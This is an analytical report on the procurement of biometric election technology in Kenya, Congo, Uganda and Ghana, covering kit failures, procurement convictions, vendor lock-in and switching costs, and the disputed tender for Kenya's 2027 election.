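The IEBC's *Post-Election Evaluation Report on the March 4th 2013 General Elections* (2014) says the kits worked all day in only 7.5 per cent of polling stations, while some worked in 80 per cent and none worked in 12.3 per cent. These figures come from 213 returning officers, each responsible for a whole constituency, so they are probably less precise than the count by domestic observers, who saw the kits fail at some point in 55 per cent of stations. Either way, staff across the country went back to the printed register.

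There is plenty of evidence that equipment was delivered late. Nation's *Face Technologies* reported the agent as saying that the first batch landed on 26 January and that some kits arrived four days before the election. The commission's evaluation cites IFES's finding that much of the equipment reached polling centres too late to be checked or tested, and that some devices lacked memory cards. International IDEA also attributes the breakdown to procurement delays.

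Poor training is just as well documented. Often 50 to 100 trainees shared one device. Some practised on laptops, then found handheld scanners at their stations on election day. Kenya's Auditor-General visited regional centres and found kits still in their packaging because officers did not know how to use them, according to Nation's *IEBC bosses ‘caused Kenya a Sh4bn loss’*.

Face Technologies denied that the equipment was at fault. In HumanIPO's *Face Technologies denies supplying faulty voter kits in Kenya*, Ian Minty, a company manager, said that the Kenya Bureau of Standards had tested the devices at the factory and that nobody reported a failure then or during training. The agent told parliament, "It is the people who were operating them that failed the machines", and added that the kits had worked in every by-election since. The commission also reports "considerable success" with the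 technology in by-elections.

This is fairly good evidence that most kits were not defective, though a by-election uses only a few of them and allows more time to prepare. The commission found in its evaluation that most of the laptop batteries ran down quickly, contrary to the supplier's specification, but could not tell whether they were faulty or staff had had no time to charge them. A former commissioner blamed the lack of charging, according to Business Daily's *Voter kits had no power, says ex-IEBC commissioner*.

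Face Technologies also bears some responsibility for problems other than broken machines. It withdrew promises it had made in its bid, could not deliver the handheld devices in the contract and sent mostly laptops instead. The commission also faulted the trainers the company provided. However, the buyer knew about several of these shortfalls before it signed.

Kenya's electronic results system also failed, but it had a different origin. The commission cancelled its tender for one in January 2013 and adopted software from IFES barely two months before the election. On polling day, some phones were still downloading the final version, a central server slowed down, and only 44.6 per cent of polling stations transmitted a presidential result. A programming error also multiplied the count of rejected votes by the number of candidates. This was a fault in the software itself, which no commercial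 vendor had sold to the commission. Officials could still add up the results by hand from the paper forms, which limited the damage. The commission's own account of the failures relies on an evaluation by IFES, which had built one of the systems under review.

### What the Kenyan convictions established

In *Odinga & 5 others v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission* (2013), Kenya's Supreme Court upheld the election result. The judges accepted Ong'ondi's evidence that the technology failed mainly because "misunderstandings and squabbles" among commission members during procurement left no time to test it. Ong'ondi had reason to blame colleagues, but the emails support his account. The judges also thought it likely that the purchase involved "impropriety, or even criminality", and recommended an investigation.

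In December 2022 a magistrate convicted James Oswago, the electoral commission's chief executive in 2013, and a deputy, Wilson Shollei, of wilfully failing to comply with procurement law. They had not put the change from handheld devices to laptops before the tender committee or had the goods inspected. Each faced a fine of 7.5 million shillings or four years in prison, and both paid the fine. The magistrate acquitted two other defendants. Kenya's anti-corruption commission (EACC) announced in *Oswago and Shollei flouted regulations in procurement of voter registration kits* (2024) that the High Court had upheld the convictions, and The Star's *Oswago* (2024) reported that Oswago would take the case to the Court of Appeal.

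Interviewed in *I'm innocent in 2013 poll scandal, says Oswago* (Awich and Osen, 2023), Oswago argues in his defence that the full commission approved the laptops in January 2013, with IFES's support, and that the law made the inspection committee independent of the chief executive. He also says the warehouse manager testified that the technology director had said there was no time to inspect the goods and that skipping the inspection would do little harm. If so, the directorate that had warned against the purchase in December was letting it through without inspection by February.

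These offences show that officials broke procedural rules meant to catch a bad delivery, but not that anyone took a bribe from Face Technologies. In its announcement, the anti-corruption commission confusingly called the case "Chickengate", the name of a separate scandal in which a British court convicted the printing firm Smith & Ouzman of bribing officials for ballot-paper contracts. In that case, British investigators found the evidence on the company's computers.

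The record firmly establishes that the verification kits arrived late, that training was poor and that procurement involved unlawful shortcuts. It establishes part of the case against the supplier. The opposition alleged that someone wanted the kits to fail but could not prove it, partly because it had no agents in more than 10 per cent of polling stations.

Failures caused by poor training can still be hard to tell apart from those caused by political interference. Kenyan researchers Gedion Onyango and Japheth Ondiek argue in Mail & Guardian's *Do politicians deliberately sabotage ICT adoption in African elections?* (2024) that politicians influence who gets technical jobs at election commissions, so a shortage of skills can result from their interference.

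### Congo 2018 and 2023: the price and the missing tender

In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the buyer's conduct is more troubling than the equipment. The electoral commission, CENI, bought touchscreen voting machines for the 2018 election from Miru Systems of South Korea, which has since won a disputed award in Kenya. Congolese law requires a transparent tender for public contracts. GIGA reports that CENI held none for this deal, which cost about $160 million, and later argued that there had been no time, a case in which the law allows an exception.

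Well before the vote, one machine broke down during a demonstration to a parliamentary committee. Opposition parties rejected the machines, saying they would make fraud easier or give the authorities an excuse to interfere. On election day, reports of breakdowns came from across the country. These reports establish that there was some equipment trouble, but not whether the machines, the power supply or the staff caused it.

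The evidence of corruption is more specific. In March 2019 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on CENI's president, Corneille Nangaa, its vice-president and the vice-president's son. The Treasury said officials under Nangaa had inflated the voting-machine contract by as much as $100 million, intending to use the surplus for personal enrichment, bribes and the campaign of the ruling coalition's candidate. If that figure and the $160 million refer to the same contract, more than half the price may have been padding. Critics in Congo had alleged in 2018 that the vice-president's son used personal connections with Miru's staff to negotiate the deal.

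A sanctions notice is weaker evidence than a conviction, because the issuing government does not have to prove its case at trial. But this one describes corruption that served a political campaign and centred on Congolese officials. It leaves unclear what Miru knew. A supplier would normally notice a customer paying far more than the goods were worth, unless the extra money went through somebody else.

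CENI hired Miru again for the 2023 election, this time to supply voter cards and election logistics. The contracts drew complaints about defective cards and the same objections to secrecy. The commission's earlier experience with the supplier had not led to a more open purchase.

An older episode suggests that Congo's problems go beyond any one company. Cheeseman and colleagues recount that an audit before the 2011 election found 700,000 duplicate registrations on the roll, but officials ruled that it was too late to remove them. The supplier then was the Belgian firm Zetes, which also faced corruption claims over the contract.

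### Uganda 2016 and 2026: when the kits work and when they don't

Uganda's 2016 election shows that the performance of the kits may be a poor measure of an election's quality. Biometric verification was generally successful, according to Cheeseman and colleagues. But the ruling party vastly outspent its rivals, the authorities arrested the opposition leader Kizza Besigye during the campaign, and reported turnout was implausibly high in ruling-party strongholds.

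On 15 January 2026 the kits failed at many polling stations, and voting started hours late in some places. The electoral commission acknowledged the failures and told its officials to continue with the paper register. This let voting continue but removed the electronic check against impersonation and multiple voting when the opposition was already alleging fraud.

The breakdown is the best-established fact, but several causes could explain it. Flat batteries, a badly loaded register and rushed training would all look much the same to a voter in the queue. The government had also cut off public internet access two days earlier, which could have stopped the kits only if they needed a connection to work. The evidence for political interference in the election more broadly, including that shutdown, is stronger than the evidence that anyone tampered with the devices. Identifying the cause would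 require records from the machines showing when each one was switched on, what error it gave, and whether it worked later in the day.

Knowing where the failures occurred would also help show whether the cause was political. In Mozambique in 2014, Cheeseman and colleagues report, the government suppressed registration in opposition areas by sending them inadequate equipment and poorly trained teams, and the distribution of the faults revealed the interference. Without station-by-station figures for Uganda, accusations and denials of sabotage are equally hard to check.

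### What a better contract or a local firm would have changed

Kenya's commission could have written delivery dates, penalties and a proper acceptance test into its contract with Face Technologies, and some of that might have helped. But its position was strongest in early December 2012, when it had signed nothing and its own technology director, who understood the problem, was recommending that it stop. The people with authority overrode him because they feared the embarrassment of cancelling. A law requiring the commission to use paper lists unless an outside body had passed the kits by a set date would have dealt with that problem better than any contract clause the commission could waive.

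A Kenyan supplier might have offered the regional support that Face Technologies refused to provide, and perhaps better trainers. It would still have had to wait for the commission to finish its tender. It would probably also have imported the devices, which Minty said were assembled in China from Chinese and American components.

Congo needed competing bids, which would have given auditors a price to compare with Miru's. The commission could avoid a tender by pleading lack of time, and this exception gave it an incentive to start late. A better law would require the commission to publish the price and its reasons whenever it used the exception. A local supplier would not obviously have been safer, because the people accused of inflating the contract were on the buyer's side. Sierra Leone bought locally for its 2023 election, and GIGA reports an allegation by the Africanist Press that contracts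 worth more than $10 million went to two Freetown companies that lacked the technical capacity to do the work.

For Uganda, the most useful contract term would have required the supplier to keep each kit's error log and give it to the parties and observers within days. People outside the commission could then have told a flat battery from a missing fingerprint record, and seen whether failures were more common in opposition districts. The logs would not have repaired a scanner on the morning of the vote, and a Ugandan manufacturer could have provided them as easily as a foreign one.

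## How lock-in forms and what it costs to leave

Error logs, penalties and acceptance tests help a commission most when it could replace a supplier that ignored them. After one or two elections with the same company, the commission often can't credibly threaten to leave, because it has organised its voter roll, equipment and staff around one product, and moving all of that to another takes money and time.

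### How a buyer gets stuck

Lock-in often starts when a vendor stores fingerprint templates in its own format. If the commission did not also keep the original images, or cannot decrypt them, it has to call voters in and register them again to change vendors. ACE Project warns that a vendor's proprietary encryption can make it impossible to change supplier and can leave it unclear who owns the database. It suggests buying the registration kits separately from the matching software, so that both suppliers have to use standard formats. When one vendor sells both, nobody else can check the quality of the fingerprints.

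The vendor may also control access to the data. Its engineers installed the servers and may be the only people with the administrator passwords. A commission can legally own its voter roll and still need those engineers to export it.

Devices can also tie a government to its vendor. To run its own program on another firm's tablet, a company needs the tablet's drivers and firmware (the low-level software that operates the hardware) and a software development kit (the tools programmers use to write for it). The French supplier Idemia, formerly Safran Morpho, sold Kenya 45,000 tablets for its 2017 election. In Biometric Update's *Fears for a safe 2022 election in Kenya* (2022), Idemia said the contract did not oblige it to deliver any of these. Kenya owned the tablets, but another supplier could not easily reprogram them without Idemia's help.

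Maintenance contracts add to the dependence because the vendor's engineers get all the practice in maintaining the system. Ghana's commission says that its staff never received the training promised in its contract, and that it paid $4 million a year to maintain a data centre its own team could largely have run. ACE Project advises commissions to require skills transfer in the specification, to train permanent employees instead of people hired for one election, and to budget enough to keep them.

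An election commission usually can't put off a purchase when its supplier raises the price, as a private company could, because a constitution or statute fixes the election date.

### What the incumbent can charge

Suppose a rival would charge $10 million to supply the next election. Switching to it would cost the commission another $4 million to move the data, retrain staff and run both systems side by side for a while. Leaving therefore costs $14 million. The incumbent, the company that already has the contract, can charge almost $14 million and still be the cheaper choice, even if its own costs are no higher than the rival's. In general, its price *P* can rise to just under

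*P* = *R* + *S*

where *R* is the rival's price and *S* is the cost of switching.

*S* grows as the election approaches. A late switch means overtime and air freight, and it raises the chance that the new system will not be ready. If *M* is the ordinary cost of moving, *u* the surcharge for haste, *q* the added probability of a failed election and *L* the cost of that failure, then

*S* = *M* + *u* + *qL*

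The table uses invented figures, with *M* at $4 million and *L* at $60 million.

| Months to the election | Haste, *u* ($m) | Added risk of failure, *q* | Cost of that risk, *qL* ($m) | Switching cost, *S* ($m) | Incumbent's highest price ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| 12 | 1 | 5% | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| 8 | 2 | 15% | 9 | 15 | 25 |
| 5 | 4 | 40% | 24 | 32 | 42 |

Even closer to the election, no rival can deliver in time, and only the commission's budget limits the price. Neurotechnology took nine months to supply Ghana's voter management software for 2020, which the company called record time. Kenya's electoral commission told a court in 2022 that procurement takes at least seven months. If delivery starts only after procurement ends, these cases suggest that a buyer who wants a credible alternative has to start well over a year ahead.

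The incumbent vendor can also influence *S*. If it is slow to hand over the data or the drivers, the commission moves down the table while it waits.

Lock-in does not always raise the total cost. A bidder that expects to charge $14 million instead of $10 million for the second election may offer to do the first for $6 million, so the commission pays $20 million over the two elections, the same as without lock-in. But companies offer that discount only if they have to compete for the first contract. A commission that skipped competitive bidding pays the later surcharge without getting the early discount. If a donor paid for the first system, the donor got the discount and the commission pays the surcharge.

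Staying costs the commission almost $14 million and leaving costs $14 million, so it loses very little by leaving. Its gain depends on how much it would cost to leave the new system. If that would cost $1 million, the new supplier can charge no more than $11 million at the next election. If it would cost $4 million again, the new supplier can charge about $14 million, as the old one did.

### Turnkey contracts and donors' purchases

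ACE Project distinguishes two ways of buying a complicated system. In a "total solution", often called a turnkey contract, the provider controls the whole process. Technology transfer should end with the commission able to repeat the process without outside help. ACE Project does not insist on technology transfer, because outsourcing is sometimes more efficient. But it says a commission should choose outsourcing deliberately, after considering lock-in, and should not end up outsourcing because the training failed. Even then, the commission needs to understand the service thoroughly and have ultimate control over it.

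Under a "build, operate, transfer" deal, a private company finances, builds and runs a system for a period of years, recovers its money through fees and then hands the system over. Governments have used the model for identity cards, where each holder pays for a card. ACE Project says it is "not necessarily recommended" for elections because of the risk of lock-in, and because the technology may be obsolete soon after the transfer. The state would then receive old servers and a large upgrade bill, and the company that built the system would be the obvious choice to upgrade it.

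Donors trying to help a country can lock it into a vendor. The ACE Project warns that commissions, assistance providers and donors can become "hostages to vendors" and end up with systems that are unsuitable or too expensive to sustain. It recommends a feasibility study covering the whole electoral cycle before anyone funds high-tech equipment.

Canada picked Safran Morpho to supply Kenya's registration kits for the 2013 election. Namu (2022), writing for the investigative outlet Africa Uncensored, also describes months of lobbying by the French embassy for the company, whose bid had ranked second, behind Smartmatic's. The Kenyan commission then had to work with Safran's data formats at the next election.

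### Ghana replaces its system, 2018 to 2020

Ghana had used biometric equipment since 2012. The integrator Superlock Technologies Limited (STL) had put the system together, with matching software from GenKey and devices from HSB, both Dutch firms. In June 2018, according to Citi Newsroom, the Electoral Commission notified STL that it had won a $56 million contract, mainly to refurbish the equipment. New leaders took over the commission that year and cancelled the contract. They decided to replace the whole system before the December 2020 election.

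The Electoral Commission of Ghana gave its reasons for replacing its system in a press briefing, *The case for a New Biometric Voter Management System*. It said the equipment was obsolete, and quoted a letter in which STL reported that 47 per cent of registration kits had failed while staff were preparing them in 2016. HSB had written that it could no longer get parts, and the servers ran versions of Windows and Linux that were no longer supported. STL also held the source code, and the commission said that relying on software it did not control was "akin to mortgaging our sovereignty to a vendor".

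It pointed to Kenya, claiming that a vendor had left the country after the 2017 election and locked up the data, which led to the rerun. In fact, Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the election over how the results were transmitted and tallied.

IMANI, one of Ghana's best-known think tanks, rejected most of this in *Why CSOs Oppose the New Biometric Voter System* (2020). It valued the existing system at $60 million and said the commission had bought at least $40 million of it since 2016. It argued that telephone companies replace worn-out parts of their networks without scrapping the rest, and that the commission had followed the same policy until 2018. It also argued that a new supplier could use the existing biometric data, because GenKey supported standard formats and the commission had the original images, from which any firm could generate new templates.

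The evidence that the system was obsolete included letters from STL and HSB, which were both in a position to sell replacements. IMANI could have pressed this conflict of interest harder. The commission says two consultants agreed that the system was obsolete, but one of them had advised the commission to adopt biometrics in 2011. IMANI says independent experts audited the system in 2016 and did not recommend replacing all of it, and it challenged the commission to publish their report.

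The commission and IMANI also disagreed about how well the old scanners read fingerprints. In the 2019 district elections, officials had to verify 34,843 of 5,431,902 voters by hand. The commission called this a threat to electoral integrity, since the 2008 presidential election was decided by fewer than 40,000 votes. IMANI replied that the rate was only 0.64 per cent and that no scanner recognises everybody. In American tests that IMANI cites, accepting 0.1 per cent of impostors could mean rejecting 1.97 per cent of genuine voters.

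The commission's regional figures make it doubtful that the whole system was obsolete. Two northern regions, Upper West and Upper East, had about 9 per cent of the voters but 48 per cent of the manual checks. Worn fingertips among farmers, or a bad batch of devices, would explain that better than a system-wide failure. The commission did mention farmers' fingers, and better scanners might have helped, but it could have bought those without replacing the rest of the system.

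### What each side said Ghana's switch would cost

The commission compared quotations from STL with the prices it expected to pay elsewhere.

| Item | STL's price to refurbish or upgrade | STL's price for new | Expected price elsewhere for new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration kit | $3,500 | $5,145 | $3,500 |
| Verification device | $244 | $917 | $400 |
| Data centre | $15 million | none given | $6 million |

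STL's prices for new equipment were far above its competitors', as one would expect from a company that thinks its customer is stuck. But IMANI notes that the commission never published the quotations or issued a formal request for them. The commission could also have asked HSB and GenKey for quotations directly, since STL was essentially an intermediary.

These figures support the commission's case less than it implied. A new kit costs no more than a refurbished one, but upgrading a verification device costs much less than buying a new one. ID Tech's *Ghana's Electoral Commission Says Biometric Voting System Could Save Millions of Dollars* gives the number of kits as 8,000, and IMANI says the commission already had 72,000 verification devices. At those quantities, refurbishing everything, with STL's data centre, would have cost about $61 million, and buying new about $63 million, ignoring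 differences in tax. The quantities are approximate, but at these prices the two options cost about the same before STL's annual fee. The commission's own consultant estimated a much larger difference, with the old system costing $74.36 million to keep and $56 million to replace.

IMANI's figure was $150 million, and much of the difference comes from what each side counted. IMANI included a fresh registration of every voter, which it expected to cost $70 million. The commission budgeted for that separately, at 390 million cedis, roughly the same amount. The commission also said it needed the equipment whether or not it compiled a new register.

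IMANI thought the equipment was overpriced too. Zimbabwe had paid Laxton $1,300 per registration kit and Nigeria $188 per verification device. IMANI adjusted prices like these for inflation, volume and specification but did not publish its method, so its conclusion that Ghana could save 60 per cent is hard to check.

The argument resumed in 2024. Biometric Update's *Ghana's election agency denies accusation that new biometric gear wasted public money* reports that the commission said a new kit cost $3,423, against $3,565 to refurbish an old one, and claimed to have saved $57.9 million. The commission calculated that saving against the price of new devices under the previous administration's plans, so the figure doesn't show what careful repair would have cost. IMANI answered that refurbishment would have cost less than a tenth of the money spent, and that the commission had left out software,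 licences, satellite links and installation.

Leaving also meant getting rid of equipment that had held voters' data. IMANI accused the commission of sending old devices to recyclers without certification for secure data destruction. The commission said it had auctioned only ten, but IMANI published photographs of what it said were thousands.

### How stuck was Ghana?

IMANI's best argument against the commission is that the commission's own staff ran at least four electoral exercises after STL left in December 2018. IMANI said this was "like no other 'vendor lock-in' situation" it had seen. But in 2024 it said it had evidence that the commission had paid STL in connection with refurbishing devices before the 2019 votes. If so, the staff were less independent of STL than IMANI had suggested. The two sides nearly agreed about STL's annual fee, which IMANI accepted in March 2020 was poor value.

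The commission designed its new purchase so that it could change vendors more easily. It split the tender into software, hardware and a data centre, required an open, standard architecture, and started about 20 months before the election so it did not have to take whatever the incumbent offered. Neurotechnology won the software contract, and Thales of France became the main hardware supplier. GhanaWeb's *IMANI points accusing fingers at EC in $72m contract* reported an unproven allegation that officials had disqualified more experienced bidders in a day to favour Thales.

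Ghana registered its voters again instead of moving their old fingerprints to the new software. This avoided the hardest part of changing supplier but cost about $70 million. The 2020 switch showed that the commission could replace a vendor if it could afford to rebuild the register from scratch. The switch did not test whether the new data would be easier to move.

### Kenya's urgent purchase of 2017

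Kenya's commission started late because court challenges had blocked its tender for the Kenya Integrated Elections Management System (KIEMS), which would register voters, verify them and send results. Namu obtained minutes of the commission's meetings from January to July 2017, which show its officials using lock-in as an argument.

In February the secretariat, the commission's permanent staff, offered two options. The commission could buy directly from a vendor, with Safran at the top of the list, or lease kits from election commissions elsewhere in Africa. Commissioners had asked the staff to compare what Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Zambia could lend, but the staff had not done so. In March the staff said Safran was the only choice, because another firm's devices might not work with its registration system. Commissioners recalled that the same staff had earlier dismissed such problems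 as "software issues". By 31 March commissioners had asked several times for a survey of market prices and still had none. Three of them objected to the cost.

The commission bought from Safran anyway, for $39,964,421, including some items it had already paid for. Some people inside the commission complained that it was "enslaved to" the company. Safran subcontracted the software for transmitting results to Scytl, a Spanish firm that the commission had not chosen.

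In the formula's terms, the staff were saying that *S* was too large for a switch to be considered, though nobody had measured it. Changing supplier four months before an election would have been very risky. But the commission had known the election date for years, and an official who wanted Safran to win could have simply waited until switching was too risky.

### The tender of 2021 and the move to Smartmatic

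After Kenya's 2017 election, the National Assembly recommended a ten-year ban on contracts with Idemia, and the High Court overturned it. Business Daily's *IEBC on the spot over new deal for French digital firm* reported that the electoral commission then tried to renew the company's five-year maintenance contract as it expired. In April 2021 the commission advertised an open tender instead, and Idemia did not bid.

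A Kenyan court case shows how litigation uses up the time that competition needs. Risk Africa Innovatis, a would-be bidder, complained to the procurement review board, which ordered fresh tender documents on 20 September 2021. Smartmatic went to the High Court, which ruled that the board had misread the law on who could complain. On 3 November, the electoral commission awarded Smartmatic the contract, which The Standard valued at 4 billion shillings. Risk Africa appealed, and the Court of Appeal upheld the High Court's decision on 4 March 2022. That was five weeks before the commission's deadline, as Kenyan law requires it to finish buying election technology at least 120 days before a general election.

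The High Court of Kenya's *Mirambo & another v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission & another* (2022) describes another challenge, in which two citizens argued that the tender had failed to give Kenyan firms the preference the law requires. The commission replied that it had given local firms that preference, and that the petitioners had come too late, since only three months remained before the election and a new procurement would take seven. The award stood, and the shortage of time protected Smartmatic in the spring of 2022 as it had favoured Safran in 2017.

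### Moving 19.8 million voters

Smartmatic, the new supplier, could not begin properly without Idemia's data. According to the Carter Center (2023), an American organisation that sent experts to the election, Idemia withheld the biometric records and refused to let the commission transfer them to Smartmatic, saying it was still owed money. People Daily's *Tussle over Sh800m debt could block IEBC register* (2022) gives the bill as 798 million shillings. Namu puts Idemia's claim at 139 million, within a total of almost a billion owed to several technology firms, and says the commission accepted 86 million. The two sides settled out of court. The Carter Center concluded that there was a "gray area" over who owns data such systems collect.

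Idemia denied any wrongdoing. It said it had delivered the development kit for the tablets free of charge on 31 March 2022, although its contract did not require this, and complained that Smartmatic had not responded to it. If the commission had listed the kit and a data export as deliverables in 2017, it would not have had to negotiate for them later.

Meanwhile the old server had reached its limit of 20 million records, so for a time the commission could enrol new voters but not process or de-duplicate them. HapaKenya's *Tech reforms that should be adopted by IEBC ahead of 2027 elections* (2026) reports that the commission shut down Idemia's system on 26 March, before Smartmatic's could handle transfers. Voters who wanted to change polling stations had to wait, and a large backlog built up.

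Innovatrics supplied the new matching software. In *Building Electoral Integrity with a Biometric Voter Database*, the company says it finished the project, including moving the old records, within four months. About 19.8 million records were moved, but at first they came without the voters' histories because the two systems worked differently. According to Nation's *Audit exposes major loopholes in IEBC voter register* (2022), the auditors KPMG wanted registration officers to have these histories so that they could investigate disputed changes. The missing histories mattered that year because voters were finding that somebody had moved them to other polling stations without their consent, and police arrested three commission officials over illegal transfers.

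The hurry also showed in a trial on 9 June, when only 1,200 of 2,900 polling stations managed to transmit results. The commission fixed the problems, and on 9 August the verification kits worked well enough that 45,991 polling stations used them and only 238 used the printed register. More than 97 per cent of the results forms were online within a day.

Reusing the old tablets kept the cost down. IEBC says it bought only 14,000 new devices, and Smartmatic's $26.7 million contract also covered software for the 41,000 older kits. Spread over all 55,000 devices, the contract comes to about $485 each. The exit looks more expensive if one compares only the per-kit prices cited in Biometric Update's *Kenyan election's poll-day success belies suspicion of Smartmatic biometric voter kits*, which are about $887 for Idemia's and $1,890 for Smartmatic's.

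### New suppliers, similar disputes

Kenya's exit worked in the narrow sense that the commission changed supplier and held an election. The commission is also better prepared for another switch, since it has the development kit for the older tablets and has moved its register once. Because of that move, any claim that the data cannot leave a vendor's system will be harder to believe.

The commission has had similar disputes with its new vendor, Smartmatic. Muthoni (2026), in *Inside Smartmatic's, IEBC war over Sh500 million debt*, reports that the company went to court to enforce an arbitration award of close to 570 million shillings. The commission had paid dollar invoices in shillings at a fixed rate of 107.90, while the company said that the dollar had reached 124.45. At those rates, a million-dollar invoice brought in about $867,000. Switching to another foreign supplier had not removed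 the currency risk. A lawsuit reported in The Standard's *IEBC sued over 'secret deal' with Smartmatic* also alleges that the company withheld its source code as intellectual property in a dispute over extending its contract.

Ghana probably improved its position more than Kenya, because it can replace the software, the devices and the data centre one at a time. But it now has several foreign suppliers instead of mainly one integrator, so its staff have to make the parts work together. If they can't, another integrator will do it for them. Both countries still depend on foreign technology, but each reduced its dependence on a particular company. Ghana started early and paid for a new register, while Kenya reused its data and devices after a dispute that could have stopped the election.

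Dawan Africa (2026) asks whether Kenya could now "understand, audit and replace" its system if a supplier disappeared. A commission can test whether it could replace its system before a dispute arises. Between elections, it could export the full register, including the fingerprint images and each voter's history, and pay another company to load it and look for duplicates. This would show which passwords, drivers or formats were missing while there was still time to demand them, and give the commission an estimate of *S* for the next price negotiation.

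## Kenya's disputed 2026 tender

Kenya is changing its election technology again for the general election of 10 August 2027. In 2022 the electoral commission, the IEBC, said its 41,000 older kits were in good working condition. Three years later it considered most of its kits outdated, and The Star (2025) reported that it wanted to replace up to 45,352 of them at about 65,000 shillings each. The commission's lawyers have since said that no company in Kenya or the rest of Africa could meet its standards. The commission therefore depends on foreign suppliers for the equipment and for much of the knowledge needed to judge it. The dispute over this purchase shows how far procurement law can help such a buyer.

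### The alleged extension for Smartmatic

In February 2026 a lawyer, Gilbert Njoroge, asked the High Court to stop the electoral commission from using Smartmatic's technology. The Standard reported his claim that the commission had extended the company's contract in November 2025, without publishing it, to cover by-elections and the 2027 general election. He also cited US criminal charges against Smartmatic executives over alleged bribes to a former election official in the Philippines. The commission's chair, Erastus Ethekon, had indicated that the commission had not yet procured any technology for 2027.

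Both accounts could be partly right. The commission still needed maintenance for its kits for by-elections, and an extension for that purpose would not amount to buying a system for 2027. IEBC's *Tender Document* (2021) offered a three-year framework contract, which fixes the terms and lets the buyer place orders as needed. People Daily's *Muturi* (2026) quotes the former attorney general Justin Muturi as saying that Smartmatic's contract expired on 21 May 2026. If so, the arrangement probably lasted longer than its original three years, though the date does not show what it covered.

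The commission's chief executive, Marjan Hussein Marjan, resigned in the same month as the lawsuit. He left by mutual agreement after a meeting where his procurement decisions were questioned, according to Njaaga (2026) in *How Marjan was forced to resign as IEBC CEO*.

### Galadirel's complaint about the August tender

On 11 August 2026 the commission advertised an international tender for a new Integrated Elections Management System, with bids due by 1 September. Bidders in such tenders must first pass a list of mandatory requirements (Obadha, 2026, *IEBC opens tenders for KIEMS kits, ballot papers and 2027 voter register*). The commission compares prices only among those that pass, so whoever writes the list has a lot of influence over who wins.

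Three days later, Galadirel Investment Limited, a Kenyan company, complained to the Public Procurement Administrative Review Board, the tribunal that hears disputes about public tenders. The commission had to suspend the purchase while the board considered the case.

Galadirel's lawyers argued that the requirements matched the record of one company, Miru Systems of South Korea. Bidders needed five years' experience in election technology, a contract worth at least $50 million between 2021 and 2025, and a single client to whom they had supplied at least 50,000 devices in that period (Nation, 2026). The lawyers also said that bidders must have worked on 11 earlier elections (Muthoni, 2026).

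The commission had reason to want a firm that had already delivered 50,000 kits, because it planned to replace more than 45,000 and buy about 5,000 spares. The $50 million threshold is harder to justify from Kenya's experience. Smartmatic's $26.7 million contract for the 2022 election would not have met it, though the company may have had larger contracts elsewhere. The choice of eleven elections is also unusual, and press accounts of the hearing give no reason for it.

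A tribunal could test for tailoring by listing the companies in the market, checking which of them pass each requirement, and asking whether the buyer needs the requirements that exclude all but one. That takes good knowledge of the market. Galadirel's lawyers mainly asked the board to compare the tender with Miru's website.

Rigathi Gachagua, a former deputy president who now leads an opposition party, went further and claimed that the specifications matched Miru's word for word. He said officials inside the commission had told him about the plan, but produced no documents, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). He wanted to keep Smartmatic because it already held the voters' data, and he alleged that moving the data could let someone tamper with the register in regions hostile to President William Ruto. Yet a critic quoted in The Standard's *Marjan's exit* had called everything connected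 with Smartmatic "contaminated" and wanted the commission to discard the register, so the commission could be suspected of preparing fraud whether it kept Smartmatic or replaced it.

### The commission's answers

In a statement quoted in *IEBC dismisses Gachagua's rigging claims* (Too, 2026), Ethekon described the specifications as "generic, performance-based, open to any qualified supplier". He said the commission had drawn them from Supreme Court directives, earlier elections and its field officers' experience. He also said the commission had not awarded the tender and didn't know who would bid.

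At the hearing, the commission's lawyers said that Galadirel had not identified any requirement that gave Miru an unfair advantage and should have asked the commission for clarification before complaining. They also objected that Miru was not a party to the case and could not defend itself. One of them, Moses Kipkogei, said of Miru, "Whether it bungled elections elsewhere we do not know." That was a fair answer in August, when nobody had bid, but the commission would need a better one before signing a contract with Miru, whose equipment and prices had already caused disputes in Congo.

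The lawyers defended the high thresholds by citing the scale and sensitivity of the election. To involve Kenyan firms, the tender required the winner to meet a 40 per cent local content target through technology transfer and local suppliers. The commission admitted one mistake, which was asking the winner to lodge a guarantee worth 20 per cent of the contract price, twice the legal maximum (Walter, 2026, *IEBC admits error in new election system tender*).

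### What the review board changed

The board ruled on 3 September, 20 days after Galadirel complained. It found that the tender document lacked "clarity, certainty and objectivity" in places, according to Capital FM's *PPARB orders IEBC to amend election technology tender*. Among other things, it faulted how the document identified technical standards, how it divided the marks for technical quality, and how the commission would check the winner's qualifications. The board told the commission to correct and republish the document and give bidders at least seven more days.

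It rejected the allegation that the commission had tailored the tender to Miru as "not proved". It also found several other complaints not proved, including those about the 30 million shillings that each bidder had to lodge as security and about compatibility with existing equipment, allAfrica reports. That finding on tailoring does not explain how the commission set its thresholds. The best evidence of that would be the commission's drafts, market research and correspondence with suppliers, which a would-be bidder does not normally see.

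Some of the faults may reflect a shortage of technical staff. Galadirel's lawyers said the tender document still contained instructions for the commission to insert the relevant standards, which suggests an unfinished template. The commission denied that anything was missing and cited 34 pages of specifications.

The board declined to redesign the system. It allowed the commission to take advice from the Public Procurement Regulatory Authority, the national regulator, but said the regulator should not determine the specifications (Walter 2026, *IEBC ordered to review & amend election systems tender*). This was reasonable, because a procurement tribunal is unlikely to know better than an election commission how a results server should work. But if the commission lacks the knowledge to write a good specification, this kind of ruling returns the problem to the people who couldn't solve it the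 first time.

Another firm, Oilmax Ventures, challenged the qualification rules in the High Court, according to Gitonga in *Firm asks High Court to halt IEBC Sh6.5b KIEMS kit tender*. In what appears to be the same case, allAfrica reports that the applicant argued that the experience and financial thresholds conflicted with the local content requirement. The tender number allAfrica gives differs from that of the tender Galadirel challenged, so the case may have concerned the commission's other big purchase, the ballot papers.

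### Fifteen days to bid, and six bids

The commission reissued the technology tender on 17 September. The People's Coalition on Electoral Reforms, a group chaired by the former chief justice David Maraga, complained formally on 25 September. It said that 15 days was too short for a major international purchase and that the tender document excluded joint ventures. It also argued that some hardware specifications and a requirement for manufacturer-branded equipment could unfairly eliminate suppliers.

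The commission also allowed 15 days in 2021, after the review board had likewise ordered fresh documents, and five firms bid. By early October, companies that had followed the 2026 tender since August had been able to prepare for about seven weeks. A short window is hardest on newcomers, which have to arrange a bank guarantee, find partners and work out how to connect their system to equipment they have never seen.

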